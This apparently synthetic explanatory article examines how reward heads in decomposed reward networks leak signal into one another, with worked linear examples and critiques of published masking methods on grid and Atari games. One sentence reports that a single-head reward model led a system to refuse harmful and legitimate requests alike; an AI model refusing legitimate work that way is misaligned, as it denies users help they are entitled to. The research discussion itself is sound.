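# Leakage between reward heads in decomposed reward networks

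## Reward heads, shared trunks and the ways one head comes to carry another's signal

A decomposed reward network is a neural network that predicts a reward in named parts instead of as a single number. In reinforcement learning an agent, such as a robot controller or a chatbot, learns to act so as to collect as much reward as possible, and the reward often mixes several concerns. A delivery robot's reward might include fuel cost, speed and safety. A chatbot's might include helpfulness, correctness and brevity. When the parts simply add up, the total is

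r = r1 + r2 + ... + rK

and each rk is one component. The network has a separate output for each component, and the output carries the component's name. Leakage is the fault in which the output named "fuel" also responds to safety, or the output named "helpfulness" also responds to length, by more than the real connection between the two would justify. It arises because the outputs share internal layers, or because the things they are supposed to measure rise and fall together in the training data, and often for both reasons at once.

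### Trunk and heads

In most of these networks, all the outputs share a stack of layers, called the trunk, which turns the input into a list of numbers called features. The input may be a game screen, sensor readings, or a prompt and its answer. Each reward head, often a single linear layer, then estimates one component of the reward from a weighted sum of the features. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a language model without its output layer as the trunk and attach one linear head for overall preference and several more for attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity.

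Some heads, called value heads or component critics, predict the discounted future sum of one reward component instead of just the immediate reward, so their output also depends on how the agent will act. An early deep-learning example is *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* by van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017). In one of their tasks, an agent collects fruit on a 10 × 10 grid with ten possible fruit locations. A hidden layer of 250 units feeds ten heads, one per location, and the agent picks its action by the sum of the heads' values. They split the reward to speed up learning, since each component depends on only a few of the state's variables. Learning improved further when they limited each head's input to the agent's position and that head's own fruit, but the same reduced network trained on the total reward did worse than before. They also point out that any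 reward function has infinitely many decompositions. The designer chooses the named components, since the total reward doesn't determine them.

Value heads make leakage harder to define. Suppose an obstacle appears on the road. A careful agent will drive round it and burn more fuel, so an accurate fuel value head should respond to the obstacle, even though obstacles belong to the safety component. Only a response larger than the true one counts as leakage, and the size of the true response depends on the behaviour the head's target assumes. In the standard version of the Hybrid Reward Architecture, each head's target assumes that from the next step on the agent will pursue that head's component alone. The fuel head's target then leaves out the extra fuel that later caution would burn, but the heads' sum generally differs from the value of the best overall behaviour. The same paper also trains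 heads on the value of acting at random, for which the sum is exact.

Named heads are mainly used to explain an agent's choices. A single value shows that an agent prefers one action to another but not why, so *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) argues for displaying the component values separately. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) takes its examples from strategy games, with components such as "enemy damage" and "ally damage". *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common refinement, the reward difference explanation, which subtracts one action's component values from another's and shows the differences as bars. If a bar labelled "fuel" includes some of the safety signal, the explanation is wrong, and the person looking at the chart has no way to notice.

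Named heads also help with debugging, because an engineer can look up which component rewarded a bad action, and with reweighting, because a user can double the weight on safety without retraining the heads. *Pragma-VL* (2026), which tested reward models for systems that handle both images and text, found that a reward model with a single head led the system to refuse harmful and legitimate requests alike with templated responses. An engineer can't break down a single score to see where such a failure began.

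Leakage depends on how the heads are trained as well as how they are connected. With a label for every component, training minimises the sum of the separate errors, (h1 − r1)² + ... + (hK − rK)², where hk is the output of head k, so each head has its own target. With only the total available, training minimises (h1 + ... + hK − r)², which doesn't determine how much of the reward each head should output. One head's output can rise while another's falls by the same amount, leaving the sum unchanged. In the extreme case, one head outputs the whole reward and the others output zero. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) train both kinds of heads on the same games in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, and take steps to avoid this extreme case. In the worked example below, leakage appears even though every head has its own exact labels.

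### Three ways to measure it

Leakage is signal in one head that belongs to another component and goes beyond what the two true components share. The second condition is the difficult one in practice. For example, fast driving burns fuel and also causes accidents, so fuel cost and risk rise together, and accurate heads for the two must do the same.

The easiest measure to compute is output correlation, which involves running the network on some data and correlating the outputs of the two heads. When the true components are correlated, this measure alone can't establish leakage, because perfect heads would have the same correlation as the components. Researchers who study human and machine graders face the same problem with the halo effect, in which one general impression influences every separate mark. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that grade essays on several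 traits, found raw halo values between 0.48 and 0.79. It attributes most of that to real ability, since writers who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. On a residual measure meant to isolate the halo, the judges averaged 0.26.

Excess shared information makes the missing subtraction explicit. It is the mutual information between the two heads minus the mutual information between the two true components:

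I(h1; h2) − I(r1; r2).

Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero when the two are independent. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage between a classifier's named outputs as a normalised version of this difference and provide ways to estimate it. For two quantities with a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²) nats. This is the two-variable case of a formula that Khan (2026) gives for any number of labels in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*.

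Cross-sensitivity is the change in one head's output when only the causes of another component change. Measuring it requires an intervention, such as moving an obstacle while holding fuel use fixed and checking whether the fuel head's output changes. This is easy in a simulator but not in text, because nobody can make an answer more polite without changing any other property. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) approximates the intervention by having a language model rewrite an answer to change one attribute and as little else as possible. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that such rewrites introduce unwanted changes that can badly bias the estimate, and they correct for this by rewriting twice.

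These measures can disagree. If two perfect heads have their names swapped, so that "fuel" outputs risk and "risk" outputs fuel, the output correlation is still correct and the excess shared information is still zero. Cross-sensitivity detects the swap, as does comparing each head with the other component's true values. Something close to a swap does occur in practice. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Xiao and colleagues that, on summaries, a language model's score for one quality can correlate more strongly with human scores for a different quality than with human scores for its own.

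### A worked example

Let the first component be r1 = x1, fuel cost, and the second r2 = x2, risk. Each has mean zero and variance 1, and their correlation in the training data is 0.9 because most of the recorded drives were either fast or slow. The network takes both x1 and x2 as input, every layer is linear, and each head has its own noiseless labels. A perfect solution therefore exists, in which head 1 outputs x1 and head 2 outputs x2.

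Start with a trunk of one unit, which can pass on only one number. All that each head can do is scale that number. The choice that minimises the two heads' combined error is proportional to x1 + x2, and both heads become

h1 = h2 = 0.5(x1 + x2).

Head 1 is then wrong by 0.5(x1 − x2), which has variance 0.25 × (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9) = 0.05. An error of 5% of the variance would pass most validation checks. But if x2 alone rises by 1, head 1 moves by 0.5. If the agent later drives in a way that removes the correlation between fuel and risk, the error variance becomes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, half the variance of the fuel signal that head 1 was supposed to track.

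The two heads still sum to x1 + x2 on every input, whether or not x1 and x2 are correlated, so no check on the total reward can reveal the fault. But the named heads can no longer be used to explain or adjust the reward. If an action raises risk by 1 and leaves fuel unchanged, the bar chart attributes half the change to fuel and half to risk. If a user doubles the weight on risk, the total becomes 1.5(x1 + x2), which ranks all actions as before.

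Two theoretical results help predict when this happens. In *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020) study linear networks with one shared module and one output module per task. They prove that if the shared module has at least as many units as there are tasks, there is an optimum at which each task gets the same solution as it would by training alone. When tasks use the same inputs and there are fewer units than tasks, the shared module keeps the few directions that best fit all the labels jointly. In the example, that direction is x1 + x2. Khan's result is more general. He treats the shared layer as a channel of limited capacity and proves that the total information it gives the heads about their own labels cannot exceed its capacity plus the redundancy among the labels, since redundancy lets the same bits serve several heads. The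 example shows the same tradeoff in terms of variance. One unit explains 95% of each label, or 190% in total, but could explain only 100% in total if the labels were uncorrelated.

Engineers often narrow the trunk on purpose, because sharing can improve accuracy when data are scarce. Wu and colleagues tested this on six sentence-classification tasks. Average accuracy rose from 82.6% with six separate models, which had 1,205 units in total, to 85.1% with the best shared module, which had 100. Accuracy fell on two of the tasks, by seven points on one of them.

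Zhang and colleagues report a larger gain for reward models. In one setting, training the preference head and the attribute heads together raised the attribute heads' score on RewardBench, a test of pairs of better and worse answers, from 66.0 to 79.9. They present this as a benefit, and it is one for picking the better answer, but it doesn't rule out leakage. The test uses the average of the attribute heads, so the score would rise whether each head had become more accurate about its own attribute or every head had absorbed some general preference.

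### Leakage without a bottleneck

Now widen the trunk so that it passes on x1 and x2 separately, and add a ridge penalty, a standard term in the loss equal to some multiple of the sum of the squared weights. Let the multiple be 0.1, added to the mean squared error. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, shows how the penalty acts: it shrinks every independent direction of variation in the data, and it shrinks the directions with the least variation most. A direction with variance d keeps a fraction d/(d + 0.1) of its fitted weight. Here the two directions are the sum of x1 and x2, with variance 1.9 once scaled to unit length, and their difference, with variance 0.1. The sum keeps 1.9/2.0 = 0.95 of its weight and the difference keeps 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Since x1 is half the sum plus half the difference, head 1 becomes

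h1 = 0.95 × ½(x1 + x2) + 0.5 × ½(x1 − x2) = 0.725 x1 + 0.225 x2.

Its error on the training distribution is about 1.5% of the variance, smaller than with the one-unit trunk and still easy to overlook.

The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that when measurements are correlated, a ridge penalty keeps the weights stable by shrinking the combinations that the data determine poorly. Here that combination is x1 − x2, the only thing that distinguishes fuel from risk. The heads are not competing for space in the trunk, because each ridge problem has its own solution, and head 1 would have the same weights if head 2 did not exist. If x1 and x2 had been uncorrelated in training, the same penalty would have given head 1 a weight of 0.91 on x1 and none on x2, which is an underestimate but not a leak. So this leakage comes from the data and the penalty together, and a separate network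 for each head would not prevent it.

Leakage can occur even without the ridge term, because dropout and early stopping, both common in training, have a similar effect. Dropout sets a random fraction φ of the features to zero at each step, so the model has to use the remaining features to compensate for the missing ones. For a linear model with standardised features, Hastie derives an equivalent ridge penalty of φ/(1 − φ) per observation, so dropping one feature in eleven reproduces the penalty of 0.1. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) lists ten earlier works that connect early stopping to ridge, and *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) describes its effect in linear regression as a quadratic penalty that depends on the data and fades as training goes on. In the example, gradient descent learns the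 sum 19 times as fast as the difference. Stopping when it has learned half of the difference leaves head 1 with weights of about 0.75 and 0.25.

With a wide trunk, no penalty and training to convergence, exact least squares gives h1 = x1 and h2 = x2, so there is no leakage despite the correlation of 0.9. This requires x1 and x2 to vary separately at least some of the time. At a correlation of exactly 1, every split of the weight between x1 and x2 fits equally well, and the solution with the smallest weights divides it equally between them. Label noise makes the fitted weight on x2 scatter around zero, with about five times the variance that uncorrelated features would give, so a small noisy dataset can produce some leakage by chance.

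The three versions compare as follows. The last row is the quickest way to tell them apart.

| | One-unit trunk | Wide trunk, ridge penalty 0.1 | Wide trunk, exact least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.5 x1 + 0.5 x2 | 0.725 x1 + 0.225 x2 | x1 |
| Error in training, share of variance | 5% | 1.5% | 0 |
| Error once the correlation is gone | 50% | 12.6% | 0 |
| Output correlation (true value 0.90) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
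| Excess shared information | unbounded | 0.61 nats | 0 |
| Cross-sensitivity of head 1 to x2 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0 |

### Why orthogonal weights still give correlated outputs

Write w1 and w2 for the two heads' weight vectors and S for the covariance matrix of the trunk's features. For linear heads,

cov(h1, h2) = w1' S w2,

where the prime turns a column of weights into a row. The exact least-squares heads have w1 = (1, 0) and w2 = (0, 1). These vectors are orthogonal, meaning that w1'w2 = 0, but the outputs have covariance 0.9, because S has 0.9 off its diagonal. Orthogonal weights guarantee uncorrelated outputs only when the features are themselves uncorrelated with equal variances. A penalty on the angle between weight vectors and a penalty on the correlation between outputs are therefore different interventions, and in this example the second would push correct heads away from the truth.

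Khan writes label correlation, the correlation between the components or their human ratings in the training data, in nearly the same form. For components that are linear in the features, with rating noise of variance σ1² and σ2², it is

w1' S w2 / √((w1' S w1 + σ1²)(w2' S w2 + σ2²)).

Human ratings can be a misleading baseline because the noise terms appear only in the denominator, which lowers the correlation between ratings. Suppose raters add independent noise of variance 0.5 to each component. The ratings then correlate at 0.9/1.5 = 0.6. A well-trained head averages the noise away, so two heads without any leakage still correlate at 0.9. Measured against the ratings, these heads show an excess of 0.61 nats, as much as the ridge penalty produced through real leakage. Unless someone has estimated how noisy the ratings are, an output correlation above the label correlation is only a reason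 to investigate.

### The remedies

Researchers have tried four main remedies. The first is a mask, a learned set of weights between 0 and 1 that selects which features a head may read. Masking x2 from head 1's input would end the ridge leak completely. The second is an independence penalty, a training loss that pushes the heads' outputs, weights or features to be uncorrelated, orthogonal or statistically independent. The third is separate encoders, which give each head or group of heads its own feature layers instead of a shared trunk. This removes the one-unit bottleneck, but a head that reads both x1 and x2 still learns from the same correlated data. The fourth is gradient stopping, which prevents some heads or losses from changing chosen layers and can extend to freezing the whole trunk. It does not separate fuel from risk if those layers already mix them.

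## Monster-Treasure: a separate masked view of the state for each head

The network in the worked example had exact labels for every component. The problem is harder when a network is trained only on the total reward and has to learn the components itself. Many splits fit the same total, so the designer has to supply a rule for choosing one. Two research groups have tested such rules on Monster-Treasure, a small grid game in which an agent looks for treasure and avoids a monster. Both groups use masks, which should limit each head to the features that its own component depends on.

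### Two precursors from 2019

Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, looked for reward components that an agent can collect one at a time. For every pair of heads i and j, they estimate how much of component i an agent collects over time when it acts only to collect component j. Training raises this amount when i and j are the same and lowers it when they differ. On a 5 × 5 grid with a reward in each corner, four heads learned to cover one corner each, but not in every run. In one failed run, one head covered all four corners, and in another, one head covered three and a second covered the fourth. A head that outputs zero early in training provides no reward for its policy to learn from, so it can stay at zero. Grimm and Singh made these failures rarer by giving extra weight to whichever head was collecting least. They still trained four decompositions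 for each experiment and kept the best.

On three Atari games, the heads hardly ever shared a reward. They scored between 0.94 and 0.995 on a scale where 0 means a reward is split evenly among the heads and 1 means it goes wholly to one head. But a high score doesn't rule out leakage, because the heads mostly divided the rewards by where on the screen the agent earned them, and one region can contain several kinds of reward. Each head's output is also a fraction of the total, so if a reward of +2 and a penalty of −2 coincide, every head outputs zero. The method only works where the designer can reset the environment to a chosen state.

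Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019) decomposed rewards without the resets in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*. In their method, DRDRL, each value head predicts a probability distribution for one component's future sum, and a loss pushes the heads to prefer different actions. They found that heads that received the same features were interchangeable and had trouble settling into separate roles. Splitting the features among the heads did not help enough. Giving each head its own learned multipliers for the shared features worked better. In the submarine game Seaquest, one head then accounted for most of the reward when the submarine surfaced with rescued divers, and the other when it shot sharks.

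### Ruling out bad splits

A year later, the same six researchers used masks instead of multipliers. *RD2* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) defines a good split of the reward by which parts of the state each head needs. In Monster-Treasure, the state consists of six coordinates, an x and a y each for the agent, the monster and the treasure. The agent earns 2 points for reaching the treasure and loses 2 for running into the monster. The monster component of the reward depends only on the positions of the agent and the monster, so its head doesn't need the treasure's coordinates.

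The paper defines a component's minimal sufficient supporting sub-state as the lowest-entropy subset of the state that predicts the component as well as the full state does. Entropy measures how much information the subset holds. From all the ways to split the total reward into K components, the paper excludes any in which one component's sub-state contains another's, then chooses the split whose sub-states have the lowest total entropy.

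The paper lists four splits that add up to the correct total but that the definition should exclude. The last row below shows the intended split.

| Head 1 outputs | Head 2 outputs | Head 1 needs | Head 2 needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| half the total | half the total | everything | everything |
| the total | 0 | everything | nothing |
| the total + f(agent) | −f(agent) | everything | agent |
| monster + half of treasure | half of treasure | everything | agent, treasure |
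| monster | treasure | agent, monster | agent, treasure |

The fourth row shows leakage most clearly, with half of the treasure reward in the monster's head and the sum still exact. The containment rule excludes all four rows because in each row one head's view includes all of the other's.

However, the definition still allows unintended splits. For example, any function f of the agent's position can be added to the monster head and subtracted from the treasure head. Both heads can already see the agent, so neither needs a wider view, and the total entropy and the sum stay the same. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that several splits can satisfy their definition and give the example of two heads that trade places, but an offset between the heads is harder to spot than a swap.

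### Masks and three losses

Each head's mask has one weight per feature, and the head's input is the features multiplied by these weights. In the grid game, the features are the six coordinates, and a head's mask is the same in every state. Three losses train the masks and heads together. One of them, the sum loss, is the squared error on the total, and on its own it would not rule out any split in the table.

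The compactness loss is meant to reduce the entropy of what each head reads. Entropy is slow to estimate, so Lin and colleagues use a shortcut. Multiplying a continuous quantity by a constant c changes its entropy by log |c|, so smaller mask weights mean lower entropy. Writing m(i,l) for head i's weight on feature l, the loss is the log of each head's total mask weight, summed over the heads:

L_mini = Σi log( Σl m(i,l) ).

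The diversity loss puts the containment rule into practice. One version compares the masks directly:

L_div1 = −Σi≠j log( Σl max(0, m(i,l) − m(j,l)) ).

A feature counts only if it is more open to head i than to head j. If head i sees nothing that head j doesn't also see, the inner sum is zero and the loss becomes infinite. The other version trains an extra network for each pair of heads, which tries to predict head i's output, hi, from head j's view. If p(i,j) is its prediction, then

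L_div2 = −Σi≠j log( (hi − p(i,j))² ),

so the loss falls when the prediction fails. This second version comes closer to penalising leakage itself, since it applies to any information about one component in another head's view, whichever features carry it. The researchers used the first version for the grid game and the second for Atari. When they left the diversity loss out on Atari, the heads fell back to a trivial split.

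In the published NeurIPS reviews of *RD2* (2020), one reviewer objected that the entropy formula holds for a constant multiplier, whereas the mask is a list of weights, and on Atari those weights change with the state. Another problem, which also affects the grid game, is that shrinking a number doesn't remove the information in it. If a mask multiplies the monster's x coordinate by 0.01, the next layer can multiply it by 100 and recover it exactly. Only a weight of exactly zero blocks a feature, and RD2's weights can approach zero but not reach it. The mask proposed in *Hide&Seek* (2026) would help because it replaces part of each feature with a random value drawn from that feature's distribution, so a feature with a small weight becomes mostly noise.

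### What the two heads learned

Lin and colleagues trained two heads on the total alone. They report that both heads' errors converged to zero, that the masks approached the intended ones, and that RD2 could "completely separate" the components. The hardest case is a step in which the agent reaches the treasure and hits the monster at once. The total is then 0, just as when nothing happens, but the head outputs are very different:

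| What happened | True treasure reward | True monster reward | Treasure head | Monster head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | −0.15 |
| Treasure only | 2 | 0 | 1.85 | 0.13 |
| Monster only | 0 | −2 | −0.14 | −1.86 |
| Both | 2 | −2 | 1.92 | −1.84 |

The paper doesn't calculate cross-sensitivity, but subtracting one row of this table from another gives a rough figure. Compared with the row where nothing happens, a treasure event moves the monster head from −0.15 to 0.13, a change of 0.28. A monster event moves the treasure head from 0.11 to −0.14, a change of −0.25. Each event is worth 2 points, so about 14% of the treasure signal and 13% of the monster signal appear in the wrong head. But when the agent has already hit the monster, adding the treasure moves the monster head by only 0.02, whereas a constant 14% leak would move it by about 0.28 again.

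An offset passed between the heads would fit the numbers better. In every row the two heads err in opposite directions, and in three of the four rows their errors cancel to within 0.04. The rows describe different moments of play, so the agent's position and action probably differ between them, and the offset could differ too. A treasure head that never received the monster's coordinates could therefore still output 0.11 in one row and −0.14 in another. Moving the monster while keeping the agent, the treasure and the action fixed would settle the question. Either way, "completely separate" is too strong for the outputs, which are off by 0.08 to 0.16 in every row. Their mean squared error is about 0.02, which is hard to tell from zero on a training curve.

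Lu and colleagues later ran the game on a 4 × 4 grid, using a mask method that also penalises overlap between the heads' views. They report the head outputs for a single state, with the agent between the monster and the treasure. This makes the comparison cleaner because only the action varies.

| | Right (treasure) | Left (monster) | Up (nothing) | Down (nothing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure head | 2.29 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
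| Monster head | −0.29 | −2.19 | −0.30 | −0.26 |

Neither head's output changes by more than 0.03 in response to the other head's event. Both outputs are offset by 0.2 to 0.3, positive in one head and negative in the other, so the offsets nearly cancel in the sum. They have little effect on a chart of the difference between two actions, but a chart of the raw outputs would make it look as if the agent had found treasure when it hasn't.

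The masks were less clean than these outputs. Over ten runs, the treasure head's mask kept some weight on the monster's coordinates. Lu and colleagues score masks by their distance from the ideal masks and consider a distance below 1 good. Masks trained on the total reward alone averaged 1.91, with a standard deviation of 1.13. A variant that trained value heads on each component's true reward averaged 0.51. The two methods differ in more than their labels, but the gap suggests that masks are less reliable when the network learns the components from the total reward alone.

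Monster-Treasure is also an easy case for masking. The monster and the treasure have separate coordinates, and the 4 × 4 version places both at random, so their positions aren't strongly correlated, unlike fuel and risk, which have a correlation of 0.9. When features are correlated, a head can infer a masked feature from others that it is allowed to read.

### Who gets the agent's coordinates

Both heads need the agent's position, but the learned masks gave it mostly to the monster head. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the diversity loss, and a short calculation shows why. If each head has a weight of 1 on the four coordinates it needs and 0 on the other two, each receives two coordinates that the other doesn't, and L_div1 is −log 2 − log 2 = −1.39. If the treasure head's weights on the agent's coordinates then drop to nearly zero, the monster head receives four coordinates that are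 almost entirely masked from the treasure head, and L_div1 falls to −log 2 − log 4 = −2.08. The compactness loss also falls, from 2.77 to 2.08. Only the sum loss opposes the change, and its effect is weak because the treasure head can scale the small inputs back up.

The researchers argue that the treasure head still uses the agent's position as long as the mask weights on that position stay above zero. That is reasonable, but the same argument applies to any small weight left on the monster's coordinates. The size of a mask weight is therefore a poor guide to how much a head uses a feature. A user who took the treasure mask as an explanation would wrongly conclude that finding treasure has little to do with where the agent is.

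### Atari: masks that follow moving objects

On Atari the input is an image, and no single feature stands for a monster or a car. The masks select from a grid of image features instead, and they change from frame to frame so that they can follow moving objects. In UpNDown, the agent earns 3 for hitting a flag and 2 for jumping on another car. In Gopher, it earns 0.15 for filling a hole and 0.8 for catching a gopher. Lin and colleagues print the head outputs for two examples of each event:

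| Event | Reward | Matching head | Other head |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpNDown: jump on a car | 2 | 1.68, 1.98 | 0.34, 0.03 |
| UpNDown: hit a flag | 3 | 2.85, 2.78 | 0.13, 0.35 |
| Gopher: fill a hole | 0.15 | 0.12, 0.11 | 0.02, 0.03 |
| Gopher: catch a gopher | 0.8 | 0.61, 0.59 | 0.21, 0.24 |

The leak is larger in Gopher than in UpNDown, where the wrong head outputs at most 17% of the reward. Gopher's hole-filling head outputs 0.21 to 0.24 when the agent catches a gopher and 0.11 to 0.12 when the agent fills a hole, so it responds about twice as strongly to the other component's event as to its own. The leak is between a quarter and a third of the gopher reward, which is more than the whole reward for filling a hole. If a user doubled the weight on hole filling to encourage it, the reward for catching a gopher would rise by more than the reward for filling a hole.

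The paper doesn't explain how the gopher signal gets into this head, but the design allows at least two routes. Each image feature summarises a patch of pixels, and a patch of ground can include part of a gopher. The mask can also carry the signal, because a network computes it from the whole image. Suppose the hole-filling head can read only one patch of ground, with a weight of 0.4 when a gopher is nearby and 0.2 when none is. Its output then depends on the gopher even though it never reads the gopher's part of the image.

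Researchers who use masks to explain classifiers have studied this second route. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that when a feature selector is trained together with a network that predicts from the selected features, the selector can pass on the answer by choosing at most one feature. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, give a small example in which the label is the sum of two independent features, each 0 or 1. The selector shows only the first feature when both are 1, only the second when exactly one is 1, and nothing when both are 0. This lets the predictor get every label right without ever seeing both features.

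Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selection avoids such leakage only if its probability depends only on the values of the selected features. The fixed masks in Monster-Treasure meet this condition, but a mask computed from the whole image generally doesn't. RD2's second diversity loss should penalize some of the leakage, since its extra networks predict from the masked features, but it evidently didn't penalize enough of it in Gopher.

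Lin and colleagues also used the reward heads to help train agents. Each reward head provides the target for a value head, so a leak in the reward head passes into the value head. The agent picks the action with the highest sum of values. They tested this on Gopher, UpNDown, Asterix and Centipede, with three runs per game. After a slow start, while the reward heads were still noisy, the agents learned from less experience than agents trained with DRDRL or with Rainbow, a strong method that doesn't split the reward. One NeurIPS reviewer was sceptical of such a large margin on an unusual choice of games, but raised the paper's score after reading the authors' reply. Faster learning is little evidence about leakage, because the agent acts on the sum of the values.

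The paper's remaining evidence is a set of saliency maps, which show how much each head's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. In Gopher, the hole-filling head's map highlights the ground and the other head's map highlights the gopher, and the researchers conclude that the maps distinguish the two events accurately. However, the hole-filling head responded more to gophers than to holes in this same game.

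Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, explain why such maps are weak evidence. Altering a few pixels usually produces an image the game could never show, so the map doesn't show how the network would respond if an object really moved. In Breakout, a map highlighted a gap in the wall of bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim for gaps. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall, the highlighting did not follow the gap. They also reviewed 46 claims that researchers had based on saliency maps. Only three came with more direct evidence, and none of these used the kind of map that appears in the RD2 paper. Atrey and colleagues recommend changing the state of the game itself. In Gopher, that would mean adding a gopher without changing the ground or the agent, and measuring how much the hole-filling head's output changes.

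## Gopher and Ms. Pac-Man: penalising overlap between heads

With RD2's masks, the hole-filling head in Gopher still responded more strongly to gophers than to holes. Lu and colleagues trained masks on the same game with a loss that directly penalises overlap between the heads' views. They also tried Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent must earn one kind of reward before it can earn another. Their results were mixed. A more basic problem is that when the true components are correlated, correct heads have something in common, and a penalty that removes it makes them wrong.

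### The losses and the variants

The method, causal state distillation, computes a mask for each head from the current screen, as RD2 does on Atari. Head i receives the masked features z(i). Four losses shape the features and the masks.

The intervention loss is meant to make the encoder ignore parts of the screen that don't affect the reward. The designer has to specify these parts in advance, and Lu and colleagues choose the displayed score for Atari games. They alter a frame by blending the amplitudes of its Fourier transform, which carry low-level image statistics, with those of a frame from which they have erased the score. The encoder then learns to produce nearly the same features for the altered frame as for the original.

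RD2's sufficiency loss is its sum loss, which measures the error in the predicted total reward. When the true reward components are known, each head trains on its own component instead.

The sparsity loss pushes each mask to let through as little as possible. Formally, it maximises H(s | z(i)), the uncertainty that remains about the screen s given only z(i). In practice, Lu and colleagues use RD2's shortcut of minimising the log of the mask weights, and also minimise their plain sum.

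The orthogonality loss is the mutual information between the heads' views, summed over pairs of heads:

Σi≠j I(z(i); z(j)).

This independence penalty applies to everything the two heads' inputs have in common. It is stricter than RD2's diversity loss, which requires only that each head's input contain something the other's doesn't. Lu and colleagues accept that some overlap is unavoidable, since both heads in Monster-Treasure need the agent's position.

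The experiments cover two variants, R-Mask and Q-Mask. R-Mask learns from the total reward alone, so someone has to inspect the trained heads and name them. Its reward heads read the masked features, and their outputs become training targets for the value heads, which read the unmasked features. An R-Mask explanation therefore shows a mask beside a value bar that the network computed without that mask. Q-Mask receives the true component rewards and has no reward heads, and its value heads read only the masked features.

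Each variant also has a "Lite" version, which drops only the sparsity and orthogonality losses. The Lite versions show the combined effect of these two losses, but no version drops just one of them.

### The value head that looked at the scoreboard

Before adding masks, Lu and colleagues trained an ordinary decomposed network on Gopher, using true rewards for each component and giving each component a value head and a reward head. They then applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that contribute most to a chosen output, to a state in which the agent had just filled a hole. Grad-CAM highlighted the scoreboard for the hole-filling value head. For the corresponding reward head, it highlighted the agent's body and the ground at the far left, which is imprecise but relevant.

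The displayed score rises with every reward, whichever component it comes from. A hole-filling head that uses the score therefore also uses information about past gopher catches, each worth about five times as much as a filled hole.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the value head went wrong because it compresses a long stretch of future reward into one number, which blurs the link between cause and effect. There may also be a simpler reason. The score tracks how far the game has progressed, which could help predict how much reward is still to come. The reward head has no such use for the score, because it only predicts the reward for the current step.

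This is one saliency map of one state, and the objections that Atrey and colleagues raised against such maps apply here too. Changing only the digits on the screen would be a better test. The intervention loss comes close to training against that change, but probably falls short because it leaves the phases of the Fourier transform untouched. Those phases carry most of the information about shapes and positions, so the digits are probably still legible in the altered frame. Lu and colleagues themselves suspect that Q-Mask, which trains with this loss, may still link rewarding behaviour to changes in the score.

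### What the two losses changed

The full results for the Atari games are below. The overlap column is what the paper calls orthogonality.

| Game and method | Fidelity | Sparsity | Overlap | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, R-Mask | 84.58 ± 0.64% | 0.106 | 9.43 | 14.54 ± 2.04 |
| Gopher, R-Mask Lite | 79.92 ± 0.95% | 0.488 | 2.8 | 12.48 ± 0.83 |
| Gopher, Q-Mask | – | 0.782 | −0.24 | 13.56 ± 2.58 |
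| Gopher, Q-Mask Lite | – | 0.468 | 5.63 | 12.17 ± 3.06 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, R-Mask | 65.75 ± 0.85% | 0.435 | −8.449 | 27.86 ± 0.59 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, R-Mask Lite | 88.16 ± 0.09% | 0.932 | 32.74 | 29.65 ± 0.16 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, Q-Mask | – | 0.00034 | 27.42 | 19.75 ± 0.11 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, Q-Mask Lite | – | 0.826 | 41.06 | 29.94 ± 0.16 |

Fidelity is the share of states in which the agent picks the same action from the masked features as from the full ones. It doesn't apply to Q-Mask, whose value heads never receive the full features. Sparsity is roughly the fraction of the input that a mask lets through, so a lower score means a sparser mask. Performance is the best score the agent reached, in units of the training reward.

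Lower overlap scores are better, as the paper's main text indicates, although higher scores are marked as better in the caption of its results table. The appendix supports the main text, because it defines the score as an estimate of the mutual information between the views, "the overlap of masks", and treats the score of 32.74 in Ms. Pac-Man as a sign that the masks closely resemble one another.

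The scale of the overlap scores is unclear. The printed formula adds the sizes of two masks and subtracts the size of their intersection, which gives their union instead of their overlap. Neither quantity can be negative for masks with weights between 0 and 1, yet two of the scores are. In Ms. Pac-Man, Q-Mask lets through only 0.03% of the input but has an overlap score of 27.42. The scores are safest used only to see whether overlap rose or fell between a method and its Lite version.

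On that reading, the two losses reduced overlap in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, R-Mask in Gopher, overlap rose from 2.8 to 9.43 although the training penalised it. The masks also became much sparser, letting through less of the screen, while fidelity rose from 79.92% to 84.58%, meaning they kept more of what the agent acts on. One plausible explanation for the greater overlap is that both heads converged on the area around the agent, where both kinds of reward occur. In the paper's example frames, both masks follow the agent and contract as it approaches the gopher. The training schedule may also have contributed, since it applied the orthogonality loss once every 100 steps and the sparsity loss once every 20.

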